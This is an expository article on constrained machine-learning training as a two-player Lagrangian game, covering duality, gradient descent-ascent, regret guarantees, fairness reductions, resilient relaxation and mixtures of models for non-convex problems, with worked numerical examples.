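# Training machine-learning models under constraints as a two-player game: saddle-point methods and their limits

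## Constrained training, Lagrangians and saddle points

Constrained training fits a machine-learning model to perform a task as well as possible while keeping certain measured quantities within stated limits. Performance on the task is measured by a loss, a number that falls as the model improves. The limits can apply to how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, how far error rates differ between groups of people, or how much memory a network uses. Saddle-point methods, also called primal-dual or Lagrangian methods, give each limit an adjustable weight and treat training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players are update rules in the training program. One changes the model to lower a combined score, and the other changes the weights to raise it.

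Many developers add each requirement to the loss with a coefficient fixed in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this when a requirement is non-negotiable. They list problems on which researchers have already used Lagrangian methods: sparse networks for the ImageNet image-recognition dataset, fairness across 100 subgroups, and safety thresholds for language models. More recently, *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a model to detect false statements by language models, with constraints on the detector's consistency across paraphrases. The method adds one number per constraint and does not change the model's architecture.

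### The constrained problem

Write θ for the model's parameters and Θ for the set of parameters on offer. The problem, in the notation of Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, is

minimise g₀(θ) over θ in Θ, subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m.

Here g₀ is the loss, and each gᵢ measures how far the model violates one requirement. A θ that meets all m requirements is called feasible. Requirements with other thresholds can be rewritten with zero on the right. For example, "quantity at most 5" becomes "quantity minus 5 is at most 0", and "accuracy at least 90%" becomes "0.9 minus accuracy is at most 0".

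A fairness example comes from US employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. This is the "four-fifths" or "80%" rule. (The rule may not last: according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review.) Suppose a hiring model gives positive predictions to a share r_A of group A, the group with the highest rate, and to a share r_B of group B. The constraint function is then

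g₁(θ) = 0.8 · r_A(θ) − r_B(θ).

A model that accepts 20% of A and 15% of B has g₁ = 0.01 and breaks the rule. Raising B's rate to 17% brings g₁ down to −0.01.

Cotter and colleagues use the same name for a stricter requirement on counts, under which at least 80% of all positive predictions must be for members of the minority group. With 800 applicants from A and 200 from B, the model that accepts 20% of A and 17% of B makes 160 positive predictions in A and 34 in B. It passes the test on rates, but only about 18% of its positive predictions are for members of B.

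For a safety example, score each response of a language model 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and require the expected score to stay at or below a threshold d:

g₂(θ) = E[harm] − d.

With d = 0.01, at most one response in a hundred may be harmful on average over the prompts in question. The constraint does not limit the rate of harmful responses to any individual prompt, so a model that always fails on one rare topic and never elsewhere can satisfy it.

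### The Lagrangian

The constrained problem is awkward for gradient-based training, which expects one number to lower. The Lagrangian supplies one. It adds each constraint function to the loss, weighted by a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0:

L(θ, λ) = g₀(θ) + λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λₘgₘ(θ).

For a fixed model, the maximum of this sum over the multipliers depends on whether the model is feasible. If it is, every gᵢ(θ) is zero or negative, so a positive multiplier can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged. The sum therefore reaches its maximum at λ = 0, where it equals the plain loss g₀(θ). If the model violates even one constraint, however slightly, increasing that constraint's multiplier raises the sum without limit, so the maximum is infinite.

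Minimising this maximum over θ therefore rules out every infeasible model and ranks the feasible ones by their loss. That is exactly the constrained problem:

min over θ of [ max over λ ≥ 0 of L(θ, λ) ].

This step requires no assumption about the shape of the functions, so it holds for neural networks as well as for linear functions. But the inner maximum jumps from a finite number to infinity at the edge of the feasible set, so a training program cannot descend it directly. In practice, the two players have to take small steps in response to each other, and the order of their moves starts to matter.

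### The order of moves and the duality gap

In the expression above the model player commits to θ first and the multiplier player answers. Now reverse the order. The multiplier player announces λ, and the model player picks the best θ for those weights. The resulting value is the dual function,

d(λ) = min over θ of L(θ, λ),

and the dual problem is to maximise it over λ ≥ 0. The original constrained problem is the primal.

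The dual value never exceeds the primal value, a fact called weak duality. For any λ ≥ 0 and any feasible θ, d(λ) ≤ L(θ, λ), because d(λ) is the minimum over all models, and L(θ, λ) ≤ g₀(θ), because the added terms are zero or negative. So each choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the loss of every feasible model. This too holds whatever the shape of the loss and constraint functions. The duality gap is the difference between the best value of the constrained problem and the largest of these lower bounds. Strong duality holds when this gap is zero.

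A saddle point is a pair (θ\*, λ\*) from which neither player gains by moving alone:

L(θ\*, λ) ≤ L(θ\*, λ\*) ≤ L(θ, λ\*) for every θ in Θ and every λ ≥ 0.

A saddle point is a pure equilibrium of the game, because each player settles on a single choice. Finding one solves the training problem. The left-hand inequality forces θ\* to be feasible, since otherwise the multiplier player could raise the score. It also forces each product λᵢ\*gᵢ(θ\*) to be zero, so any constraint that θ\* satisfies with slack has a zero multiplier. Hence L(θ\*, λ\*) equals g₀(θ\*). The right-hand inequality makes this at most L(θ, λ\*), which is at most g₀(θ) for any feasible θ, so no feasible model does better than θ\*. The argument does not need convexity, but whether a saddle point exists can depend on it.

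### A worked example: minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1

The answer is plainly x = 1, with cost 1, which makes the machinery easy to check. The constraint function is 1 − x, and the Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = x² + λ(1 − x).

For fixed λ, the derivative in x is 2x − λ, so the model player's best reply is x = λ/2. Substituting gives the dual function

d(λ) = λ²/4 + λ − λ²/2 = λ − λ²/4.

| Multiplier λ | Best reply x | Cost x² | Violation 1 − x | Dual value d(λ) |
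|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

If the multiplier is too small, the model player violates the constraint, and if it is too large, the model player goes further than the constraint requires, which raises the objective. The dual function peaks at λ = 2 with value 1, which equals the primal optimum, so the duality gap is zero. The saddle point is x = 1, λ = 2. At x = 1, the Lagrangian equals 1 for every λ, so the multiplier player cannot gain by changing λ. At λ = 2, the Lagrangian is (x − 1)² + 1, which is smallest at x = 1.

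The slope of the dual function, 1 − λ/2, equals the violation 1 − x at the best reply. In general, the slope equals the violation wherever the best reply is unique, so the multiplier player can increase the dual function by measuring violations. It raises λ while the model breaks the constraint and lowers λ, though never below zero, when there is slack.

The multiplier λ = 2 also measures how fast the minimum objective rises as the constraint tightens. If the constraint is x ≥ c, the minimum objective is c², which rises at a rate of 2c per unit of c, or 2 at c = 1. Moving the limit from 1 to 1.1 raises the minimum from 1 to 1.21, an increase of 0.21, while the multiplier predicts 0.2. For larger moves, the prediction is only a lower bound. Moving the limit from 1 to 2 raises the minimum by 3, while the multiplier predicts 2. In a safety problem, a multiplier of 2 on expected harm would mean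 that cutting the permitted harm rate by one percentage point raises the task loss by roughly 0.02. A multiplier of zero means that, to first order, a slightly tighter limit would not raise the loss.

### When a saddle point exists

The example worked because its functions are convex. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, as with a bowl. A function is concave if its negative is convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A constrained problem is convex when g₀, every gᵢ and the set Θ are all convex.

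The general result behind this is the minimax theorem. If the payoff is convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's, the minimiser can guarantee the same value whether it moves first or second. The standard version also assumes that the payoff is continuous and that both players choose from convex, compact sets, where compact means closed and bounded.

A small game shows what can go wrong when the theorem's conditions fail. One player picks a number a between 0 and 1 to maximise (a − b)², and the other picks b in the same range to minimise it. If the minimiser moves second, it copies a and the value is 0. If it moves first, its best choice is ½, the maximiser then picks 0 or 1, and the value is ¼. The payoff is convex in a, but the theorem needs it to be concave, and the game has no pure equilibrium. Randomising removes the gap between the two values. If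 the maximiser picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the minimiser's best answer is still ½, the value is ¼, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose probability distributions over their moves and care about the average payoff. The average payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so it meets the theorem's convexity and concavity conditions.

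In the Lagrangian game, the multiplier player never needs a mixed strategy, because L is linear in λ, hence concave, and only the mean of a random λ affects the payoff. If the problem is convex, L is also convex in θ, since a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. The losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so their Lagrangian may have no saddle point. The model player may then need a mixed strategy, which is a mixture of models from which the system draws one for each decision. Any guarantee about constraints then holds on average over the draw.

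Even a convex problem can lack a saddle point, because the multipliers range over an unbounded set. Consider minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0. The only feasible point is 0. The dual function is −1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. The duality gap is therefore zero, but the multiplier player has no best choice, so there is no saddle point. Slater's condition excludes such cases. It requires some point θ₀ that satisfies every constraint strictly, gᵢ(θ₀) < 0 for all i. In a convex problem with a finite optimum, it guarantees strong duality and a finite best λ. If some feasible model attains the optimum, that model and the best λ form a saddle point.

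The room to spare also limits how large the multipliers can get. Uzawa, in *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming*, derives a bound that, rewritten for minimisation, reads

λᵢ\* ≤ (g₀(θ₀) − g₀(θ\*)) / (−gᵢ(θ₀)).

The numerator is the extra loss at the comfortable point θ₀, and the denominator is its margin on constraint i. In the x² example, the point x = 2 gives (4 − 1)/1 = 3, which is above the true multiplier of 2. Cotter and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers to make the multiplier player's set compact, and use the same kind of margin to show that a large enough finite cap exists.

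Ramirez and colleagues mention a language model required to produce no unsafe responses. Expected harm cannot fall below zero, so no model can satisfy this constraint strictly, and Slater's condition fails. Raising the threshold slightly above zero restores the condition, provided that some available model has expected harm strictly below the new threshold.

### Origins

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928, for games with finitely many moves in which players may randomise. In *Nonlinear Programming* (1951), Kuhn and Tucker extended the connection between minimax problems and constrained optimisation beyond the linear case. They showed that, for differentiable concave functions and under a mild condition on the feasible set's boundary, solving a constrained maximum problem is equivalent to finding a saddle point of its Lagrangian. They also interpreted the multipliers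 as prices. William Karush had already stated the necessary conditions for an optimum in an unpublished master's thesis in 1939.

In *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima* (1951), the economists Arrow and Hurwicz proposed computing saddle points by following gradients. Their later article *Gradient Methods for Constrained Maxima* (1957) introduced the subject through a game between "player 1" and "player 2". Uzawa's chapter in a 1958 book with Arrow and Hurwicz analysed the method in discrete steps and interpreted the multiplier update as a market price adjustment, in which a factor's price rises when demand exceeds supply, falls when supply exceeds demand, and never becomes negative.

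Three decades later, Platt and Barr brought the idea to neural networks in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1987), representing each multiplier as an extra "neuron". They pointed out that gradient descent on all the variables fails because, with the network's state held fixed, it can keep lowering the Lagrangian by sending a multiplier to infinity. They therefore reversed the sign of the multiplier's update, so that the state descends the Lagrangian while the multiplier ascends it. They tried this method and a variant on the travelling-salesman problem and on decoding noisy signals. According to *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), gradient descent-ascent is now the standard primal-dual scheme in constrained deep learning.

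## The training loop and what regret bounds guarantee

Gradient descent-ascent plays the Lagrangian game in small steps, and it adds only a few lines to an ordinary training program. Each round runs as follows:

1. Measure every constraint function gᵢ on the current batch of training examples.
2. Add the dual step size times gᵢ to the multiplier λᵢ.
3. Reset any negative multiplier to zero.
4. Take one gradient step on the loss plus the constraint functions, using the new multipliers as weights.

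With dual step size η and primal step size α, the updates are

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η gᵢ(θ)),

θ ← θ − α (∇g₀(θ) + λ₁∇g₁(θ) + … + λₘ∇gₘ(θ)).

The earlier limit was one harmful response in a hundred. With a dual step of 0.5 and a multiplier that starts at zero, a batch of 100 responses with 3 harmful ones has a violation of 0.02 and raises the multiplier to 0.01. Each batch without harmful responses has a slack of 0.01 and lowers the multiplier by 0.005. Two such batches bring it back to zero, and clipping keeps it there after a third. Without clipping, the third batch would make the multiplier negative, and training would favour harmful responses because they would lower the combined score.

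### Three rounds by hand

The problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1 has its saddle point at x = 1, λ = 2. Starting from x = 0 and λ = 0, with a dual step of 0.5 and a primal step of 0.25, the loop gives:

| Round | Violation 1 − x | New λ | Slope 2x − λ | New x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.938 | −0.688 | 0.297 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 1.289 | −0.695 | 0.471 |

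The multiplier passes 2 in round 9, and x passes 1 in round 11. x peaks at about 1.01, then settles back to 1. In other games, the overshoot persists and the last iterate keeps cycling.

These rounds update the multiplier first, as in the *Constrained Optimization Overview* in the documentation for humancompatible-train, a library for constrained training. The simultaneous version computes both steps from the old values, so x would have stayed at 0 in round 1.

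The multiplier is a running total of past violations. In the table, 0.5 × (1 + 0.875 + 0.703) gives the final λ of 1.289. Clipping can only push the total up, so for a multiplier that starts at zero,

average violation over T rounds ≤ final λ / (ηT).

If the multiplier is 2 after 1,000 rounds with η = 0.5, the average violation is at most 0.004. The inequality makes no assumption about the model, so it holds for neural networks too. But it bounds only the average violation over all the models produced during training, each measured on its own batch, and it gives no information about the loss.

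Developers can use a library instead of writing the training loop themselves. Cotter and others at Google wrote TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO). *Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) presents a PyTorch library of the same name, modelled on TFCO, and reports that TFCO is no longer actively maintained. A Cooper user writes a function that returns the loss and the constraint violations, then picks one optimiser for the model and another for the multipliers. The example code uses a step size of 0.001 for the model and 0.01 for the multipliers. The paper notes that gradient descent-ascent can diverge in general min-max games, although it has worked in practice on constrained problems.

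### Gradient steps and best responses

A gradient step slightly improves the model against the current multipliers. The convergence proofs often assume a much stronger procedure, a best-response oracle, which takes the multipliers and returns a model whose Lagrangian is within ρ of the lowest possible value. Cotter and colleagues pair such an oracle with gradient steps for the multipliers.

In the x² example, the exact best response is x = λ/2. If λ starts at 0, the oracle returns x = 0, 0.25 and 0.4375 in the first three rounds, and λ rises to 0.5, 0.875 and 1.156. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to λ = 2, without overshooting. For a neural network, each round would require a complete training run, and no practical procedure guarantees a model close to the global minimum.

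### Regret

Regret measures how much worse a player did over all rounds than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Let θₜ and λₜ be the choices in round t. Averaged over T rounds, the two regrets are

model player: (1/T) Σ L(θₜ, λₜ) − min over θ of (1/T) Σ L(θ, λₜ),

multiplier player: max over λ of (1/T) Σ L(θₜ, λ) − (1/T) Σ L(θₜ, λₜ).

Adding them cancels the term they share:

max over λ of (1/T) Σ L(θₜ, λ) − min over θ of (1/T) Σ L(θ, λₜ).

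This sum is the equilibrium gap. The first term is the most the multiplier player could get against the mixture of all the models so far. The second is the least the model player could lose against the average multipliers. If the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, so the mixture and the average multipliers form an approximate equilibrium. Freund and Schapire established this link between regret and equilibrium in 1996, and Kearns, Neel and colleagues restated it for classifiers under constraints in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017).

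It is therefore enough for each player to use an update rule whose average regret shrinks towards zero. If the model player uses an exact best response, it has no regret at all, because its choice in every round is at least as good as any fixed model. If the multiplier player uses gradient ascent on a bounded set with a suitable step size, its average regret over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, whatever the model player does.

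The oracle version of the x² example shows the calculation. Suppose the multiplier may not exceed 4. Because x stays below 1 throughout, the best fixed multiplier in hindsight is 4. The total regret after three rounds is

4 × 1 + 3.5 × 0.75 + 3.125 × 0.5625 ≈ 8.4,

and it never passes 12.6, so after 1,000 rounds the average is below 0.013. By then the average x is 0.996. Every model along the way breaks the constraint, and so does their average, by 0.004. Regret bounds promise approximate feasibility, and a developer who needs x ≥ 1 exactly would have to train with a slightly stricter limit.

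### The guarantee of Cotter and colleagues

Cotter and colleagues convert the equilibrium gap into statements about the constrained problem. Let R be their cap on the sum of the multipliers. Suppose the gap after T rounds is at most ε, and let the system draw one of the T models at random, each with probability 1/T. Write ‖λ̄‖₁ for the sum of the average multipliers. Their Theorem 1 gives two bounds:

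- The expected loss is at most ε above the loss of the best feasible model.
- The expected value of each constraint function is at most ε / (R − ‖λ̄‖₁).

The bound on the loss comes from letting each player switch strategies while the other stays fixed. If the multiplier player switches to λ = 0, the Lagrangian equals the mixture's expected loss. If the model player switches to the best feasible model, the Lagrangian is at most that model's loss. The mixture's expected loss therefore exceeds the best feasible loss by no more than the gap.

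Let v be the largest expected constraint violation. Putting the whole budget R on that constraint would add Rv to the expected loss, while the average multipliers add at most ‖λ̄‖₁v. The difference, (R − ‖λ̄‖₁)v, cannot exceed ε either.

The bound on violations is useful only if the average multipliers stay well below the cap. Slater's condition guarantees this. If some available model satisfies every constraint with a margin γ, Theorem 1 gives a bound much like Uzawa's:

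‖λ̄‖₁ ≤ (ε + range of the loss) / γ,

where the range is the difference between the highest and lowest loss of any available model.

Lemma 1 supplies ε. Let B bound the length of the vector of constraint values in any round. With a dual step of R/(B√(2T)) and an oracle that is accurate to within ρ,

ε = ρ + R·B·√(2/T).

Suppose ρ = 0, R = 10, B = 1 and T = 20,000. Then the dual step is 0.05 and ε is 0.1. If the margin is 0.5 and the loss has a range of 1, the average multipliers sum to at most 1.1/0.5 = 2.2, so the expected violation is at most 0.1/7.8, or about 0.013. Halving ε takes four times as many rounds.

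The choice of R involves a trade-off. With everything else as before, the bounds are:

| Cap R | Excess loss ε | Bound on ‖λ̄‖₁ | Bound on violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 2.04 | none |
| 3 | 0.03 | 2.06 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 2.10 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 0.011 |

A cap of 2 is too small for the margin to give any guarantee. Raising the cap from 10 to 20 doubles the possible excess loss and barely tightens the constraint.

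### Fair classification with an exponentiated gradient

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) built a practical algorithm from these parts in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They consider classifiers that predict 0 or 1 and focus on two definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires every group to have the same rate of positive predictions. Equalized odds requires the rates to be equal across groups among people with the same true label. Because the model player may choose a mixture of classifiers, the game has a saddle point for any type of classifier, including decision trees and neural networks.

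Their model player gives a best response by solving an ordinary classification problem with altered costs. For demographic parity, predicting 1 for a member of group a incurs an extra cost of

λₐ/pₐ − (sum of λ over all groups),

where pₐ is the group's share of the data and λₐ is positive if the group's rate is too high and negative if it is too low. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, with λ = 0.1 for A and 0 for B. A positive prediction then costs 0.1 more than usual in A and 0.1 less in B. Wrongly rejecting a qualified member of A now costs 0.9 more than accepting them, and in B it costs 1.1 more. Any learning algorithm that accepts a weight for each training example can work with such costs, and it needs no knowledge of the fairness definition.

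The multiplier player uses an exponentiated gradient. It keeps a running total sₖ of the step size times the violation of constraint k and sets

λₖ = R · exp(sₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

With R = 10 and two constraints whose totals are 2 and 0, the multipliers are about 7.9 and 1.1. They are always positive and sum to less than R, so the rule needs no clipping. The algorithm stops once neither player could gain more than a chosen ν by changing its strategy.

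For demographic parity among *a* groups, Agarwal and colleagues prove that this takes at most 16R² log(2*a* + 1)/ν² rounds. With R = 10, ν = 0.1 and two groups, that is roughly 260,000. With a hundred groups, the bound is only about 3.3 times as large, because it grows logarithmically with the number of constraints. On the training data, the violation exceeds the permitted level by at most (1 + 2ν)/R, or 0.12 here. This bound is much looser than the 0.013 above, but it requires no margin.

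They tested the method on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, passing the bar exam, and occupations in the Dutch census. The base classifiers were logistic regression and boosted decision trees. On held-out data, the method matched or beat reweighting the examples, relabelling them, and adjusting a finished classifier's outputs, within statistical uncertainty. Almost all the approaches removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, and the largest relative increase in error was on the Dutch census. Adjusting the outputs made disparities indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more errors than the game-based method made at a similar disparity.

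The output is a mixture of classifiers, but some users need a single one. For them, the same work describes a grid search, which trains one classifier for each of many fixed settings of the multipliers and lets the user choose. With two groups, demographic parity needs a one-dimensional grid. With four groups, demographic parity needs three dimensions and equalized odds needs six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider computationally impractical.

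### More constraints than anyone can list

A classifier can treat each listed group fairly and still discriminate against combinations of groups. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no black women. They call this fairness gerrymandering. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later evidence that common fairness methods often satisfy the constraints on separate attributes while violating them for combinations of attributes.

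One remedy is to constrain every subgroup, but a program cannot store a multiplier for each, because d yes-or-no attributes define 2ᵈ combinations and numerical attributes define infinitely many groups. Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem by making the multiplier player, which they call the Auditor, give a best response too. Against any mixture of classifiers, the Auditor's best response is to put the whole budget on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if there is no violation. The program therefore has to find only one subgroup per round.

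Finding the subgroup with the largest violation is itself a learning problem, since the Auditor must predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of subgroup, so their theorems assume an oracle for each player. The constraints weight each disparity by the size of the subgroup. A gap of 50 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of the population counts as only 0.005, so small groups receive limited protection.

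Their first algorithm adds random noise to the model player's best responses and provably finishes in a polynomial number of rounds. For 1,994 records, an accuracy of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, however, the formula gives about 6.6 million rounds, each with many calls to the oracle. For the experiments, they switched to fictitious play, in which each player gives a best response to the average of the other's past moves. This calls each oracle once per round, but is proven to converge only in the limit.

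The task was to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. The protected subgroups were all those that a linear rule could define using 18 attributes, mostly about race. Linear regression replaced both oracles. Error and unfairness oscillated at first, and most runs had roughly settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The resulting classifiers ranged from an error of about 0.21 with no detected unfairness to an error of 0.12 with an unfairness of 0.025. Always predicting low crime gives an error of 0.30. These figures come from the training data, and if the regression missed the worst subgroup, the classifier would look fairer than it is.

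### More than two classes

Two papers from 2026 extend the approach of Agarwal and colleagues to predictions with several possible outcomes. In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) impose a parity constraint for every combination of group and class, and their method can enforce demographic parity and equalized odds together. They tested three variants with logistic regression on seven multi-class datasets. In 90.5% of the comparisons, at least one variant matched or beat the unconstrained model on both fairness and F1 score, a measure of predictive quality, and beat it on at least one. Predictions became slightly worse on the two datasets with the most classes. A rival method that rebalances the training data did better than two of the three variants on an overall trade-off score and was the best method with random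 forests.

The convergence theorem allows the oracle an error of up to τ and adds τ to the equilibrium gap, but the size of that error is uncertain. In each round, the algorithm gives every training example one adjusted label and one weight, so all the other classes count as equally wrong. With three or more classes, the Lagrangian can assign those other classes different costs, so even a perfect solution to the weighted problem may not be a best response.

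In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the oracle with a few gradient steps per round. Their loss function gives each class its own cost, and they prove that minimising it exactly yields a best response. If the gradient steps in round t leave the model νₜ short of a best response, the equilibrium gap is at most the average of the νₜ plus a term proportional to 1/√T. That term grows with the square root of the number of constraints, which is faster than in the exponentiated-gradient bound. On four datasets, including face images classified by a deep network, they report a better balance of accuracy and fairness than existing methods.

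The guarantee again applies to the average classifier. To get a single deterministic classifier, Zhang and colleagues fix the multipliers at their average and train once more, accepting that this may reduce accuracy somewhat or violate the constraints slightly.

### What the theorems assume

The oracle is the most demanding assumption in these results. Its error ρ does not shrink with more rounds. In the example with R = 10, setting ρ = 0.05 raises ε from 0.1 to 0.15 and the bound on violations from 0.013 to 0.019. More training cannot bring ε below 0.05. For a neural network, nobody knows ρ, because computing it would require the global minimum of the Lagrangian. Cotter and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent in place of the oracle in their experiments and acknowledge that it has no guarantees on a non-convex problem.

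Without an oracle, a developer can still check part of the guarantee. The average violation of the models from a run can be measured on the training data. So can the multiplier player's regret, since the best fixed multipliers in hindsight put all the weight on the constraint with the largest average violation. A developer can therefore verify that a mixture nearly satisfies the constraints on the training data, but cannot verify that its loss is close to the best achievable, because the model player's regret cannot be measured.

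Convex problems don't need an oracle, because gradient steps have low regret on convex losses. With suitable step sizes, the averaged iterates of ordinary gradient descent-ascent form an approximate equilibrium. The mixture is also unnecessary, since convexity makes a single model with the averaged parameters at least as good as the mixture on the loss and on every constraint. This argument fails for neural networks. The theorems also don't cover the last iterate, which is the model most developers would deploy.

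### When no model meets the constraints

Some sets of requirements have no solution. Parity between groups is always achievable if the model class contains a classifier that accepts everyone, because that classifier treats all groups alike. Absolute limits, however, are not always achievable. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) limits the forecasting error at every future time step and notes that there may be no parameters that satisfy all the limits if they are too strict. It is hard to tell in advance which limits to relax, because the effect of relaxing a limit depends on the model class, the data and the learning algorithm.

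Suppose a developer adds the constraint x ≤ 0.5 to the x² problem while keeping x ≥ 1. The constraint functions 1 − x and x − 0.5 sum to 0.5 for every x. With a dual step of 0.5, the sum of the two multipliers grows by at least 0.25 per round, so it reaches a cap of R = 10 within 40 rounds. Without a cap, it would grow forever.

Under the cap, the multiplier player does best by putting the full weight R on the largest violation, so the model player minimises the loss plus R times that violation. In the example this gives x = 0.75, where both constraints fail by 0.25. Any R above 1.5 gives the same answer, and the loss has no influence on x.

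Theorem 1 gives no useful bound here, because the average multipliers approach R and ε/(R − ‖λ̄‖₁) becomes very large. Agarwal and colleagues likewise warn that their guarantees become vacuous if a user combines fairness definitions that contradict each other. Multipliers that climb to the cap and stay there may mean the constraints are infeasible, although a cap that is too low for a feasible problem has the same effect.

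Resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets training decide how far to relax each limit. It gives every constraint a slack uᵢ ≥ 0 and charges for it:

minimise g₀(θ) + h(u) subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ uᵢ for every i.

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) works this out for the quadratic cost h(u) = (β/2)(u₁² + … + uₘ²). For fixed multipliers, the best slack is uᵢ = λᵢ/β, so the constraints that are hardest to meet are relaxed the most. Each multiplier then rises only while the violation of its constraint exceeds λᵢ/β, which keeps it from growing without bound. In the conflicting example with β = 20, training settles at x ≈ 0.71 with multipliers of about 5.7 and 4.3. The constraint x ≥ 1 is relaxed by 0.29 and the constraint x ≤ 0.5 by 0.21.

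*Feasible Learning* (2025) applies a resilient variant to problems with a separate constraint on the model's loss for each training example. For a classifier, limiting the usual cross-entropy loss to 0.5 means assigning a probability of at least 61% to the correct class. A single mislabelled or ambiguous example can make such a problem infeasible, so some form of relaxation is hard to avoid. The paper's experiments used Cooper and covered image classification, estimating age from photographs, and fine-tuning a Llama language model with 8 billion parameters.

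The quadratic cost also relaxes constraints that the model could have met. With x ≥ 1 as the only constraint and β = 20, the resilient solution is x ≈ 0.91, even though x = 1 is feasible. Raising β to 200 brings it to 0.99. Such a violation may be acceptable for a forecasting target, but a developer with a legal or safety limit would have to set a stricter threshold to compensate, or first find out whether the original constraints are feasible.

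## Non-convex models: missing equilibria and mixtures of models

The regret theorems give guarantees for a mixture of models, but most developers want to deploy one network. On a non-convex problem, the game may have no equilibrium with a single model, in which case training longer will not make it converge to one.

### A game without a saddle point

Cotter and colleagues give a small counterexample in which the game has no saddle point, even though a best feasible point exists. The model has two parameters, which can take any values in a rectangle. The loss is strictly concave, so its graph is a dome, and three linear constraints leave a feasible triangle that contains none of the rectangle's corners. Adding multiples of the linear constraints to the loss keeps it strictly concave, so for any multipliers the Lagrangian's minimum over the rectangle lies at a corner. Every corner violates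 a constraint, so the multiplier player can always gain by raising that constraint's multiplier.

A problem with one parameter shows the same failure in numbers:

minimise cos x over 0 ≤ x ≤ π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.6.

On this interval the cosine falls and the sine rises as x grows. The best single choice therefore goes right up to the limit, at x ≈ 0.64, where sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. The Lagrangian is

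L(x, λ) = cos x + λ(sin x − 0.6).

Both the cosine and the sine are concave on this interval, so for any λ ≥ 0 the Lagrangian is lowest at one of the endpoints. It equals 1 − 0.6λ at x = 0 and 0.4λ at x = π/2, and the dual function is the smaller of the two.

| Multiplier λ | L at x = 0 | L at x ≈ 0.64 | L at x = π/2 | Best reply | Violation sin x − 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | π/2 | 0.4 |
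| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | π/2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 or π/2 | −0.6 or 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |

The dual function reaches its maximum of 0.4 at λ = 1. The best single choice has an objective value of 0.8, so the duality gap is 0.4. No multiplier makes x ≈ 0.64 the best reply, so no fixed penalty can select it. As λ passes 1, the best reply jumps from a point that exceeds the limit to one far below it.

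### The mixture that closes the gap

Suppose the system picks x = 0 with probability 0.4 and x = π/2 with probability 0.6. The expected sine is 0.6, which meets the limit exactly, and the expected cosine is 0.4, half the value for the best single choice. This mixture and λ = 1 form an equilibrium because both points are best replies to λ = 1, and changing λ does not change the expected Lagrangian when the average violation is zero.

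Training with a best-response oracle finds this mixture without settling on one point. With a dual step of 0.5, each round at π/2 raises the multiplier by 0.2 and each round at 0 lowers it by 0.3. Starting from λ = 0, the loop soon repeats a five-round cycle, with three rounds at π/2 and two at 0. The regret theorem applies to the mixture of all these rounds, while the last iterate either violates the constraint or satisfies it by more than necessary.

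Averaging the parameters cannot replace the mixture. The weighted average is x = 0.6 × π/2 ≈ 0.94, where the sine is about 0.81 and the cosine about 0.59. This single model breaks the limit and has a higher objective value than the mixture.

Meeting a safety limit on average can give much less protection than it seems to. In the cosine example, 60% of draws come from a model that breaks the limit. If sin x were the share of harmful answers, that model would give only harmful answers, and the other model would give none. In a milder case, the limit is 1% harmful answers, and a mixture meets it exactly by using a model with a 0.5% harm rate for 90% of its answers and a model with a 5.5% harm rate for the rest.

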